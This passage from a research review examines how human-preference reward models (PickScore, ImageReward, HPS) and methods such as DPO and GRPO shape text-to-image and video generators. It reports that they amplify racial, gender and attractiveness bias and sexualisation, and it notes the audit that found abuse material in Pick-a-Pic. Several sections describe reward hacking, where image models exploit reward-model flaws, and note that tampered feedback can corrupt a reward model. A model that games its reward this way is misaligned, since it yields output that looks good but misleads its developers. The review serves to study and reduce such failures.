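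For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application and advertised it on social media. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose the better one or declared a tie. A new picture then replaced the rejected one. Users judged pictures made from their own prompts, so they knew what they had wanted. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on these choices.

For a successor to HPS, *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead hired 57 contractors, 50 to rank pictures and seven to check their work. The pictures came from nine image generators and a collection of real photographs. The contractors ranked the pictures for each prompt by preference, considering both their appeal and how well they matched the prompt.

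*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had the most detailed instructions for raters. The team recruited raters through a professional labelling company, tested them, and turned away those who often disagreed with the researchers. Each rater first checked the prompt for problems, then rated each picture, and then ranked the four to nine pictures for that prompt from best to worst.

| Reward model | Who judged | How they judged | Comparisons or choices |
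|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 2,659 Discord users | Sent one picture back for refinement | 25,205 |
| PickScore | 4,375 web application users | Chose the better of two pictures, or a tie | 583,747 |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | Ranked pictures by preference | 798,090 |
| ImageReward | Trained raters from a labelling company | Ranked pictures using a written guide | 136,892 |

ImageReward is the only one of the four whose raters had to look for harm. They scored each picture from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt, and fidelity (whether objects had the right shape and the picture was free of errors). They also ticked boxes if it contained sexual or violent content, defamed a group, or caused psychological discomfort. They had to consider harm when ranking, but unlike VisionPrefer, ImageReward has no separate numerical score for harmlessness.

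Under the guide, when the criteria conflicted, raters were in most cases to put harmlessness and fidelity above the match to the prompt, so a less toxic picture should rank above a more toxic one that followed the prompt better. They could reverse this order if one picture matched the prompt clearly better, was only slightly more harmful, and did not involve a sensitive area. Nudity was acceptable if the prompt called for art, but not in pictures of real people.

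These instructions had limited influence on the reward model because Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward only on the rankings. A problem that a rater ticked affected training only if it led the rater to rank the picture lower. On average across types of prompt, raters marked distorted bodies in 21 percent of pictures, but they marked none as defaming a protected group. Either the pictures contained no such content or the raters did not recognise it, and in both cases ImageReward had no examples to learn from.

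The other datasets lack examples of harm because their makers tried to keep such content out. The HPS researchers removed pictures that the bot's detector had flagged as potentially sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts with certain phrases and banned users who made such pictures. The HPS v2 team had ChatGPT rewrite user prompts into plain sentences, which sharply reduced the number that an automatic filter scored as highly explicit. These are sensible ways to protect raters and the public, but they leave few comparisons from which a reward model could learn to score a harmless picture above a harmful one.

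The remaining choices largely reflect prompt fidelity. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) describes pairs of high-quality pictures in which people consistently chose the one that followed the prompt more closely, such as the one with two portals when the prompt asked for two. The choices also reflect how good the pictures look. When PickScore and the plain CLIP score disagreed, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often gave the prettier picture the higher score, sometimes even though it followed the prompt less closely.

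### From choices to scores

A comparison shows which of two pictures someone preferred, but training needs a score for a single picture. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every picture has a hidden score and that the probability of choosing picture A over picture B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

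Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is σ(0.8), or 69 percent. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater picked B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training changes the reward model more strongly to bring the scores closer together or reverse them. ImageReward uses this loss. PickScore uses an equivalent one for clear choices and, for ties, sets a target of 50 percent for each picture.

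The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would change nothing. This means the scores have no natural zero that separates acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones. If a rater compares two degrading pictures and prefers the one with better lighting, the model learns to score that picture higher, but not that both should have been rejected. A hard constraint against such pictures has to come from a source other than these comparisons.

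People also disagree about which picture is better, which limits how accurate any such score can be. ImageReward's raters agreed with each other on about 65 percent of pairs, and its reward model predicts the human choice about as often. PickScore reached 70.5 percent on its own test, slightly above the 68 percent scored by human judges. Those judges, friends and colleagues of the researchers, had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted. In the HPS v2 data, raters agreed on only 65 percent of comparisons between two versions of Stable Diffusion, but on more than 90 percent when one model was clearly worse. Some disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste or values, but a single score per picture treats both as noise.

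### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a fixed set of pictures that its original version had made. In *reinforcement learning*, the model keeps generating new pictures during training, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. The model can therefore learn to make pictures that it would almost never have produced before.

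*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train diffusion models with a reward based on human ratings. The method treats the removal of noise as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the current noisy picture and produces a slightly cleaner one. Only the finished picture receives a reward. The program then raises or lowers the probability of every step that led to it, in proportion to that reward. Good and bad steps toward the same picture are therefore adjusted in the same way, but the errors average out over many pictures.

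To limit reward hacking, Fan and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. In simplified form, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where p is the model in training and p₀ is the original. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and grows as p makes pictures that p₀ would rarely make. Nobody can compute it directly for finished pictures, so Fan and colleagues add up the divergences at the individual denoising steps. They prove that this sum is never smaller than the divergence they want to limit.

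They tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", with ImageReward as the reward model. Without the penalty, the model could produce rabbits with oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the pictures scored well on both ImageReward and a separate model that predicts how attractive a picture looks. In a comparison on four prompts, eight human raters preferred pictures from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those from a model fine-tuned on a fixed set of images, for both prompt fidelity and image quality.

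The penalty has a side effect that matters for bias. The distribution that maximises the formula is

p(x | c) ∝ p₀(x | c) × exp(r(x, c) / β).

If two pictures have the same reward, ideal training doesn't change their relative frequency. For example, if the original model draws a man for 90 percent of its "surgeon" pictures and the reward model scores men and women equally, 90 percent of the surgeons will still be men after training. If the reward model scored men 0.5 higher and β was 0.5, the share would rise to 96 percent. This kind of training therefore doesn't correct a skew unless the reward favors the less common pictures, and a small difference in scores can greatly change how often each kind of picture appears.

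Fan and colleagues report success in reducing a bias. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to produce pictures of whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, it produced flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. This is a good example of human feedback correcting what a model learned from the web, but the bias was toward a brand, and the experiment did not test how the model depicts people. Fan and colleagues point out that the method works with any reward, so someone could use it to reduce offensive images or to make better deepfakes.

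Researchers can also use a reward model to compute how small changes in a picture would change its score, then adjust the image model to raise that score. Xu and colleagues did this with ImageReward. They found that its scores are uninformative in the first 15 of 40 denoising steps but separate good pictures from bad after step 30, so they apply the correction at a random step among the last ten. People preferred the resulting pictures to the original model's in 58 percent of comparisons. When ImageReward instead chose the best of 64 pictures from the original model, people preferred that picture 73 percent of the time. Selecting pictures also compared well with changing the model in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

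### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is slow and often unstable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives three reasons: every update requires new pictures from the current model, the developer has to train and run several large models at once, and the image model can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the image model on pairs of pictures that people have already compared. Researchers invented DPO for language models in 2023 and later adapted it for images as Diffusion-DPO.

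Sun, Xia and colleagues, in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, set out the derivation in general form. It starts from the same goal as before, a high reward with a KL penalty. The formula for the best possible model can be solved for the reward:

r(x, c) = β log[p(x | c) / p₀(x | c)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

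In other words, if training had worked perfectly, one could read off a picture's reward from how much more likely the new model makes it than the old one did. Inserting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant, because both pictures belong to the same prompt. For a preferred picture w and a rejected picture l, the loss becomes

L = −log σ( β log[p(w | c) / p₀(w | c)] − β log[p(l | c) / p₀(l | c)] ).

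Training can also work without a reward model. The image model only has to learn to make the preferred picture more likely, relative to the original model, than the rejected one.

Since a diffusion model's probabilities are impractical to compute, Diffusion-DPO again replaces them with noise-prediction errors. The program adds noise to both pictures, and the original and new models each estimate that noise. Suppose the original model has an error of 0.20 on each picture, while the new model has 0.18 on the preferred picture and 0.21 on the rejected one. The error has fallen by 0.02 on the first and risen by 0.01 on the second, a difference of 0.03. With β set to 50, the loss is −log σ(1.5) = 0.20, compared with 0.69 at the start of training, when the two models were identical.

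*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that, on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, training with Diffusion-DPO raised Stable Diffusion XL's average ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 0.58. A separate score for attractiveness stayed at 5.99 with Diffusion-DPO. However, these scores come from models, and ImageReward was trained on the same general kind of comparison as Diffusion-DPO.

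DPO is also limited by how little information its data contains. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that each pair has a single label, which Diffusion-DPO applies evenly to the whole picture and every denoising step. If the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, one picture may win only because the number is legible, yet training also pushes the model toward that picture's background and lighting. The paper's method uses the original model to estimate where the two pictures differ in ways that relate to the prompt, and gives those areas more weight. Human raters preferred its results to those of Diffusion-DPO in 63 to 71 percent of comparisons.

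This remedy could be counterproductive for reducing harm. A method that concentrates on the prompt's words may give less weight to differences that match no word in the prompt, such as sexualisation that the prompt did not mention. Xu and colleagues designed ToPO for quality and prompt fidelity and tested it on those.

Sun and colleagues note that the usual form of the KL penalty also tends to make a model concentrate on a narrow range of outputs. They tried other measures of divergence in its place and found that the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the best balance between human preference scores and variety. The choice of measure influences how many different kinds of people a model will draw for the same prompt.

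### Group-relative optimisation

Much recent work has returned to reinforcement learning in a form called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which also came from language models. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, explain the version for images, Flow-GRPO. For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures, and the reward model scores all of them. The program then computes an *advantage* for each picture,

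Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / s,

where Rᵢ is the picture's reward, μ is the group's average, and s is its standard deviation. Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If four pictures have rewards of 0.31, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21, their average is 0.26 and their standard deviation is about 0.036, so their advantages are 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The group average replaces an extra network that earlier methods often needed to estimate the expected reward for each prompt. The program also caps how much a single update can change the probability of any denoising step, so that one picture that scored well by chance cannot change the model too much.

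Many newer image models follow a fixed path from a given sample of noise to a finished picture, which leaves no alternatives to explore. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little randomness at each step during training. The model then follows different paths, and the rewards show which ones led to better pictures.

Like the Bradley-Terry model, GRPO is purely comparative. Rewards of 0.91, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.81 would yield the same four advantages as the example above. If all four pictures were harmful, the least bad would still get an advantage of 1.39, and training would make it more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. Four rewards that differ only in the third decimal place can produce the same advantages as four that differ widely, even if the small differences are reward model errors.

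### A training process from 2026

The report on reinforcement learning for Qwen-Image-2.0, an image generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how a large developer now combines these methods. The developers tested two ways of collecting human ratings. Annotators either compared two pictures or scored each one from 1 to 5 for its quality and for the absence of errors. The developers trained a reward model on each kind of data and used both to train the image model. Judging by sample pictures, they found that individual scores led to better textures and fewer errors. They suggest this is because a score records how good a picture is, while a comparison records only which is better.

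Individual scores also have a fixed meaning, so an annotator could give two bad pictures a 1 each. This would remove one obstacle to learning about harm if developers asked annotators to rate it. The Qwen developers use three reward models for text-to-image generation. One covers prompt fidelity, one covers aesthetics, and one covers portraits, including "facial attractiveness" and realistic skin and hair. Safety rewards exist, but none of the three models in this influential form of "human feedback" measures harm or fairness.

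Each reward model is a version of Qwen's vision-language model, a chat model that also accepts images as input. It writes out its reasoning about the picture and then gives a score. The reward is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which gives a finer scale than a single score would. If the model assigns 20 percent to a score of 3, 50 percent to 4 and 30 percent to 5, the reward is 4.1. The program converts each of the three rewards into advantages separately, so that a reward with a larger numerical range does not dominate, and then adds the advantages using weights that vary by category. For portrait prompts, the portrait reward gets more weight.

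Several of the developers' choices are defences against reward hacking. When they trained on all 40 denoising steps, the pictures deteriorated within a few rounds. They now train on a selection of mostly early steps, which determine the picture's layout and are harder to exploit. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another defence, an additional reward model that detects visual errors and consistently reduced them in several training set-ups. These measures protect image quality, which developers can see deteriorating. A decline in fairness or safety would be harder to notice in a sample of attractive pictures.

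The developers also drop prompts for which all of the model's pictures receive similar rewards, because these contribute little to training. But if every picture for a prompt had the same fault, and the fault lowered their rewards equally, training would skip that prompt.

The interests of users can conflict with those of the people shown in generated images. Image generators often use *classifier-free guidance*, which compares the model's estimate with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. In the report, rewards rose when the developers left guidance out of training entirely, but the model could no longer render some styles well or reproduce the faces of well-known celebrities. The developers treated this as damage and changed the procedure to prevent it. The change helps users who want a film star in a poster, but a film star who fears deepfakes would have been better off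 if the model had remained unable to reproduce celebrity faces.

The training raised the model's rating from 1115 to 1193 in a public arena, where people vote between pictures from unnamed models. With that 78-point gap, the new version should win about 61 percent of direct comparisons with the old one. The model's overall score on Qwen's own benchmark rose from 55.2 to 57.8. The company's earlier *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the improvements for text prompts as better textures and more realistic images. Neither the rating nor the benchmark score shows whether the model became more or less likely to produce sexual content, stereotypes or convincing pictures of real people.

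### Model judges in place of raters

In the Qwen process, annotators score pictures at the start and the public votes at the end. Model judges score all the pictures in between. The benchmark also uses a model judge, trained on 130,000 examples that 80 professional artists labelled. In such a system, "human feedback" means that a model has learned to imitate human scores and then scores pictures that no rater has seen.

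The use of a reward model in place of human raters to choose training pictures dates back to HPS. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on choices made by Discord users, then used it to sort a large collection of generated pictures into preferred and non-preferred ones. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both groups, adding "Weird image." to the start of the prompts for the non-preferred pictures, so that the model learned to associate the phrase with such pictures and could later be steered away from it.

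Some developers also replace the original human labels with a model's judgments, as with VisionPrefer. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that trained a smaller open model to copy the evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, and developers can have images checked for harm without exposing people to them. But the judging model may not itself be trained well enough to provide the right reward, which Lamba and colleagues call a "chicken-egg problem".

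The older reward models are poor judges of safety. Zhou and colleagues report results on MJ-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers the safer of two pictures. Excluding ties, ImageReward chose correctly in 39 percent of cases, HPS version 2.1 in 41 percent and PickScore in 42 percent. All three did worse than chance, although they were good at spotting pictures with visual errors. An image model trained against one of them could therefore receive a higher reward for the less safe picture. The test does not establish the cause, but the results are consistent with how researchers collected the data, since harmful pictures were rare and raters mostly rewarded looks and prompt fidelity.

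GPT-4o chose the safer picture every time it rated the two differently, but it often gave both the same rating. When ties counted as errors, its accuracy fell to 35 percent. Zhou and colleagues trained their own reward model, LLaVA-Reward, with separate add-on parameters for prompt fidelity, visual errors and safety. Its larger version reached 94 percent accuracy when ties were excluded and 59 percent when they counted as errors. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise unsafe pictures if its training data address safety directly.

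## Does training on what people prefer make images safer or fairer?

Most preference data record only which picture somebody liked better. The safety case for human feedback assumes that these choices also reflect people's objections to harm and stereotypes. Researchers can test this assumption by changing pictures to raise their score from a reward model trained on such choices, then checking whether the pictures also become safer or more varied.

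In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several reward models, including PickScore, ImageReward and HPS. Higher scores often came with more sexual content and fewer kinds of people.

### Pushing pictures toward higher scores

The researchers left the image models as they were and adjusted only the starting noise. They used three models that turn noise into a picture in a single step, which makes it cheap to compute how a small change in the noise would change the reward. In simplified form, each round of the procedure applies

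ε ← ε + η ∇R(G(ε, c), c),

where G(ε, c) is the picture that the image model makes from noise ε and prompt c, R is the reward model's score, ∇ gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After 100 rounds, the program has found noise from which the same image model makes a higher-scoring picture.

The test for sexual content used prompts for full-body photos of men and women, mostly in everyday situations such as eating a pizza or holding a book. A classifier sorted the pictures from before and after the procedure into one neutral category and three levels of unsuitable content. Another program measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face.

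PickScore had the largest effect. Averaged over the image models, it raised the classifier's flag rate by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 points for pictures of men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. ImageReward produced a similar gender gap in flagged pictures with one of the three image models. The classifier may be more likely to flag a woman's body than a man's in similar clothing, which would exaggerate the gap. However, the researchers compared each picture with its earlier version, so a constant bias would partly cancel out.

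They then tested whether raising the reward changes who appears in an image. The prompts named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. Image models rarely draw a Black woman for "a doctor", so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce one, and did the same for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Then they raised the reward and checked whether the person's race or gender had changed.

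| Reward model | Pictures of non-White people that became White-presenting |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |

Pictures of White people almost always continued to show White people. With ImageReward, more than 39 percent of the pictures of women also turned into pictures of men.

The change depends on whether the reward is raised or lowered. When the researchers ran the procedure in reverse, lowering the reward, pictures of Black, Latino and Asian people mostly still showed people of the same group. Disturbance alone therefore can't explain the change, as it might have if the starting noise was so unusual that any disturbance returned the picture to the image model's default.

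The percentages are still a poor forecast of what preference training would do. Steering the noise for one picture differs from fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour on every prompt and often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The image models were also distilled, or trained to imitate slower models in fewer steps, and distilled models have biases of their own. A CLIP model classified race and gender by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had reported theirs. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the classifier and the reward models could share some errors.

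### Scores for matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues also looked at the scores directly, without changing any pictures. They used three collections of matched pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. For each reward model and prompt, they fitted a regression,

s = a₀ + a₁ · race + a₂ · gender + a₃ · (race × gender) + error,

where s is the reward. If the reward measured only quality and prompt fidelity, a₁, a₂ and a₃ should be close to zero for a prompt that mentions neither race nor gender. In many cases they were not.

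HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest average rank and Asian people the lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so these two reward models seem to favor White faces whatever the prompt. VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the picture shows what the prompt says, ranked White people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones. Training an image model on HPS would therefore risk making it generate White people too often, and training it on VQAScore would risk making it associate race with character.

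The largest gender differences involved jobs. In one collection of matched faces, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps named an occupation. Reward models generally scored men's faces higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and women's faces higher for jobs held mostly by women. However, they also scored men higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, with no matching advantage for women in majority-male jobs.

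The gender gaps were smaller in a collection whose pictures included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave the reward model better evidence of a person's job than the face did. The matched pictures also differ in small details besides race and gender, such as earrings, facial hair or background, which could account for part of a gap. But the same pattern appeared across collections and reward models, so these details are unlikely to explain all of it.

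### What raters reward

Some of the bias begins with the raters. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and to rate how attractive they found each face. Two faces in each set were real photographs, but the researchers told participants that AI had generated all of them. Comparing only the real photographs within each set let the researchers largely rule out differences in image quality.

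People ranked faces higher when they found them attractive, even when they were told to judge "image fidelity/quality". The bias was stronger when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference. The study was small, but the effect was statistically clear under both instructions.

The researchers found the same bias in reward models. They used an editing program to vary 40 facial features one at a time in 100 photographs, then measured how closely each feature tracked the reward model's score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, including HPS v2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Plain CLIP, which several of these reward models started from, did not show the pattern, so the bias probably came from the preference data.

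Fine-tuning on these scores passed the bias on to the image models. Mannering and colleagues trained one model with HPS v2.1 and another with PickScore, and the faces became more attractive, noticeably younger and more often female. They also used HPS v2.1 to steer the noise of existing models for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". In one model, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPS score rose too, although the picture now contradicted the prompt, so preference training would here fail even the user, whose wishes it is mainly supposed to serve.

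Preference data can also contain illegal material. Kirstain and colleagues built the Pick-a-Pic dataset to bring image models closer to what users want, and they recommended PickScore for evaluating new models. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) later audited the dataset in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* and found child sexual abuse material among the pictures users had preferred, along with pornography and sexualised pictures of women and girls.

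The auditors drew ten random samples of 1,000 entries from the training data and kept the preferred picture from each entry. A program labeled the objects and people in every picture, and the auditors counted which labels appeared together. Labels for nudity and underwear appeared with "girl" and "woman", so the auditors looked at the pictures themselves. Some of the prompts for these pictures were as plain as "An asian woman".

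Pick-a-Pic's keyword filter could not catch a harmful picture made from a harmless prompt. The web application also gave users no way to record that they objected to both pictures. They could only choose one, declare a tie or give up on the prompt.

The dataset's makers took it offline promptly after the auditors told them, but this did not change the reward models already trained on it. The audit is stronger evidence that the dataset contained such pictures than of how common they were. PickScore, which was trained on this dataset, also caused the largest rise in sexual content in the 2026 experiment, which suggests that the pictures and the rise may be connected. Retraining PickScore on a cleaned dataset and repeating the experiment would show whether they are.

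### From preference data to a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning experiments show more mixed results for fairness. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnic bias from preference data through reward models and into fine-tuned video generators. Developers often train video generators with reward models made for still images.

Researchers started with pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In the HPS v2 data, raters more often preferred the picture of the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users more often preferred the picture of the woman for 11 of 18, a margin that could easily arise by chance.

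The researchers then had each reward model score pictures of men and women for prompts that did not mention gender, such as "an Indian person is baking". Finally, they fine-tuned the same video model with each reward model in turn. The table gives the score gap in standard deviations and the researchers' measure of gender bias, converted to the share of videos that showed men.

| Reward model used for training | Score gap, men minus women | Videos showing men |
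|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |

Training with HPS v2.0 worsened an already strong skew toward men, while training with PickScore or HPS v2.1 reduced it considerably. In every case, the change matched the reward model's own bias. Nobody had designed PickScore or HPS v2.1 to favour women, so the improvement was a side effect. Because two versions of the same reward model had opposite effects, it is hard to say that human feedback in itself makes a model more or less fair.

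Ethnic variety did not improve as gender balance did. When the prompt named no ethnic group, two videos of the same activity from the original model had only a 14 percent chance of showing people from different groups. That chance fell to 10 percent with HPS v2.1, the reward model that improved gender balance most, and barely changed with PickScore, at 15 percent. These results are less certain than those for gender, because the AI models' labels matched people's labels less closely for ethnicity.

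A reward model's bias also does not determine how a finished product will behave. T2V-Turbo, a published video model trained with HPS v2.1 and two other scoring models, showed men in 92 percent of videos, compared with 88 percent for the model it was based on.

Counting how many men and women appear misses part of the harm. PickScore led to more women in the videos that Cai and colleagues tested, but in the noise experiment it also sexualised women more than any other reward model did. A developer who checked only those counts would see PickScore as an improvement.

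### Why small preferences become large skews

In the video experiment, a score gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a drop of 20 or 30 percentage points in the share of men. Such small differences can have large effects because of the mathematics of preference training.

Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales:

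p*(x | c) = p₀(x | c) exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other distribution does better, because the training goal for any distribution p works out to

average reward − β KL(p ‖ p₀) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*).

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore largest when p equals p*.

Suppose a prompt can produce two kinds of picture, A and B, and every picture of a kind has the same reward. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

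P(A) / P(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

The reward gap is in an exponent, where a small β magnifies it. The next table shows A's share after ideal training when its reward is 0.1 higher than B's.

| Penalty strength β | If A starts at 50% | If A starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 94% |

With β at 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 shifts two equally likely kinds of picture, A and B, to about 99 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means raters choose A over B only about 52 percent of the time, so a barely noticeable preference among raters can nearly eliminate B from the model's output. The last column shows that a favoured minority can also become a large majority, so the same mechanism could correct a skew or reverse it.

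Training can change the share of men and women in a model's pictures even when both groups have the same average reward. Suppose every picture of women has a reward of 0.5, while half the pictures of men have 0.4 and the other half 0.6. Ideal training weights each picture by exp(r/β), which at a β of 0.02 gives the highest-scoring pictures nearly all the weight. The share of pictures showing men would rise from 50 to about 99 percent. An auditor who compared only average scores would conclude that the reward model was fair.

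Actual training does not reach this ideal. Developers usually stop early, which limits the skew, but training can also lose variety that the formula would preserve. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) showed this in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, using a toy dataset of points in eight clusters, four labelled good and four bad. Ideal training would keep all four good clusters. Direct preference optimisation departed from that result, and when training continued for too long, the model overfitted and stopped producing some kinds of output, a failure called *mode collapse*.

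### How much variety is lost

Over-optimising a reward can make a model's pictures less varied even while each one remains attractive. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this "preference mode collapse" in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They built a test of 3,200 prompts that ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts, and kinds of lighting and colour, then measured how different the resulting pictures were. They compared the original FLUX model with three versions trained to raise the HPS v2.1 score, one each with the group-relative methods DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO and one with their own method, D²-Align.

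| Variety of | Original FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Styles (higher is more varied) | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Layouts (higher is more varied) | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Lighting and colour (higher is more varied) | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO scored about 75% lower than the original model for variety of style and more than 50% lower for variety of lighting and colour. Both GRPO models produced nearly identical faces when prompted for different people.

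Flow-GRPO raised the HPS v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367 but lowered the score on GenEval, a test of prompt fidelity, from 0.663 to 0.517. It also lowered a separate score for attractiveness. When the score used for training rises but independent measures fall, that is a typical sign of reward hacking. Choosing a model by HPS v2.1 alone would have meant choosing the one with the least variety.

Adding the CLIP score as a second reward made Flow-GRPO's faces about as varied as the original model's, although its styles were still less varied. A stronger KL penalty is another option, but Chen and colleagues object that it slows training and that developers must find the right strength by trial and error. The penalty also limits how far the model moves without changing the direction in which the reward pushes it.

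D²-Align tries to change that direction. The idea came from an observation about glossy pictures, which HPS v2.1 tends to overrate. When the researchers added the word "realistic" to the prompt of such a picture, its score dropped to a level closer to human judgement. They replaced hand-picked words with a list of numbers, b, that a program adds to or subtracts from the prompt's embedding t inside the reward model:

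t₊ = normalise(t + b), t₋ = normalise(t − b), t̃ = t₋ + ω(t₊ − t₋).

The reward then measures how well the picture matches t̃ instead of the original prompt. The researchers set ω, which controls the strength of the correction, to 1.5. Training first keeps the image model fixed and finds the b that gives its pictures the highest corrected scores. It then keeps that b fixed and trains the image model on the corrected reward.

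The resulting model was more varied than the original FLUX on all four measures, and people preferred its pictures to those of the competing methods. Its GenEval score of 0.636 was much better than Flow-GRPO's but slightly below the original's.

To avoid over-optimisation during direct preference optimisation, Jiang and colleagues fine-tune a model only briefly and keep the original beside it. At each denoising step, they start from the original model's noise estimate and add the difference between the two models' estimates, multiplied by a chosen strength. This gave higher rewards and more variety than ordinary Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. Users can also reduce the preference effect without retraining.

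Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, criticize preference labels that treat every choice as equally decisive. They replace "A won" with an estimated probability that people would choose A. If the estimate is close to 50 percent, the pair has almost no effect on training. This should help when raters barely prefer one image to the other. However, the probabilities come from PickScore, so any bias in PickScore would carry over into the new labels.

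These gains in variety do not guarantee a fairer mix of people. Each prompt in the D²-Align test specifies the features to draw, so the test measures whether a model can draw different faces on request, not whom the model draws when the prompt leaves that open. Jiang and colleagues measure the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of pictures. A model that drew every surgeon as a man could still score well on that measure by placing each one in a different hospital.

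### Could better data fix the problem?

Supporters of human feedback can reply that these are faults of particular datasets and reward models, which developers could find and repair. The best evidence for this is a second experiment by Cai and colleagues, who deliberately changed the preference labels. They built about 2.9 million pairs showing a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same activity, then made two versions of the data, one always preferring the man and the other the woman. They added ordinary preference pairs to both versions, trained a reward model on each, and used each reward model to fine-tune the video model.

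The original model showed men in 90 percent of videos. Training with the reward model that favoured men raised this to 98 percent, and training with the one that favoured women lowered it to 65 percent. The two sets of gender labels were exact opposites, so the experiment is strong evidence that preference data can control a skew. Anyone who can tamper with the feedback can therefore also corrupt the reward model.

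The researchers chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to leave the original skew in place. The formula for ideal training supports this expectation, since pictures with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Removing bias from the ratings is therefore not enough to repair a skew. Developers also have to give pictures of the underrepresented group extra reward, in an amount suited to the particular image model, so they have to decide what mix of people they want.

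Changing how researchers collect ratings may also help. Mannering and colleagues found less attractiveness bias when they asked raters about quality instead of aesthetic preference. ImageReward, whose raters followed detailed instructions and scored several qualities before ranking, had the least attractiveness bias of the five preference-trained reward models. The researchers suggest that its procedure made raters pay more attention to quality, though other differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

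A developer can also correct a finished reward model. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score S according to the predicted attractiveness A of the face:

Ŝ = S + k₁A + k₂.

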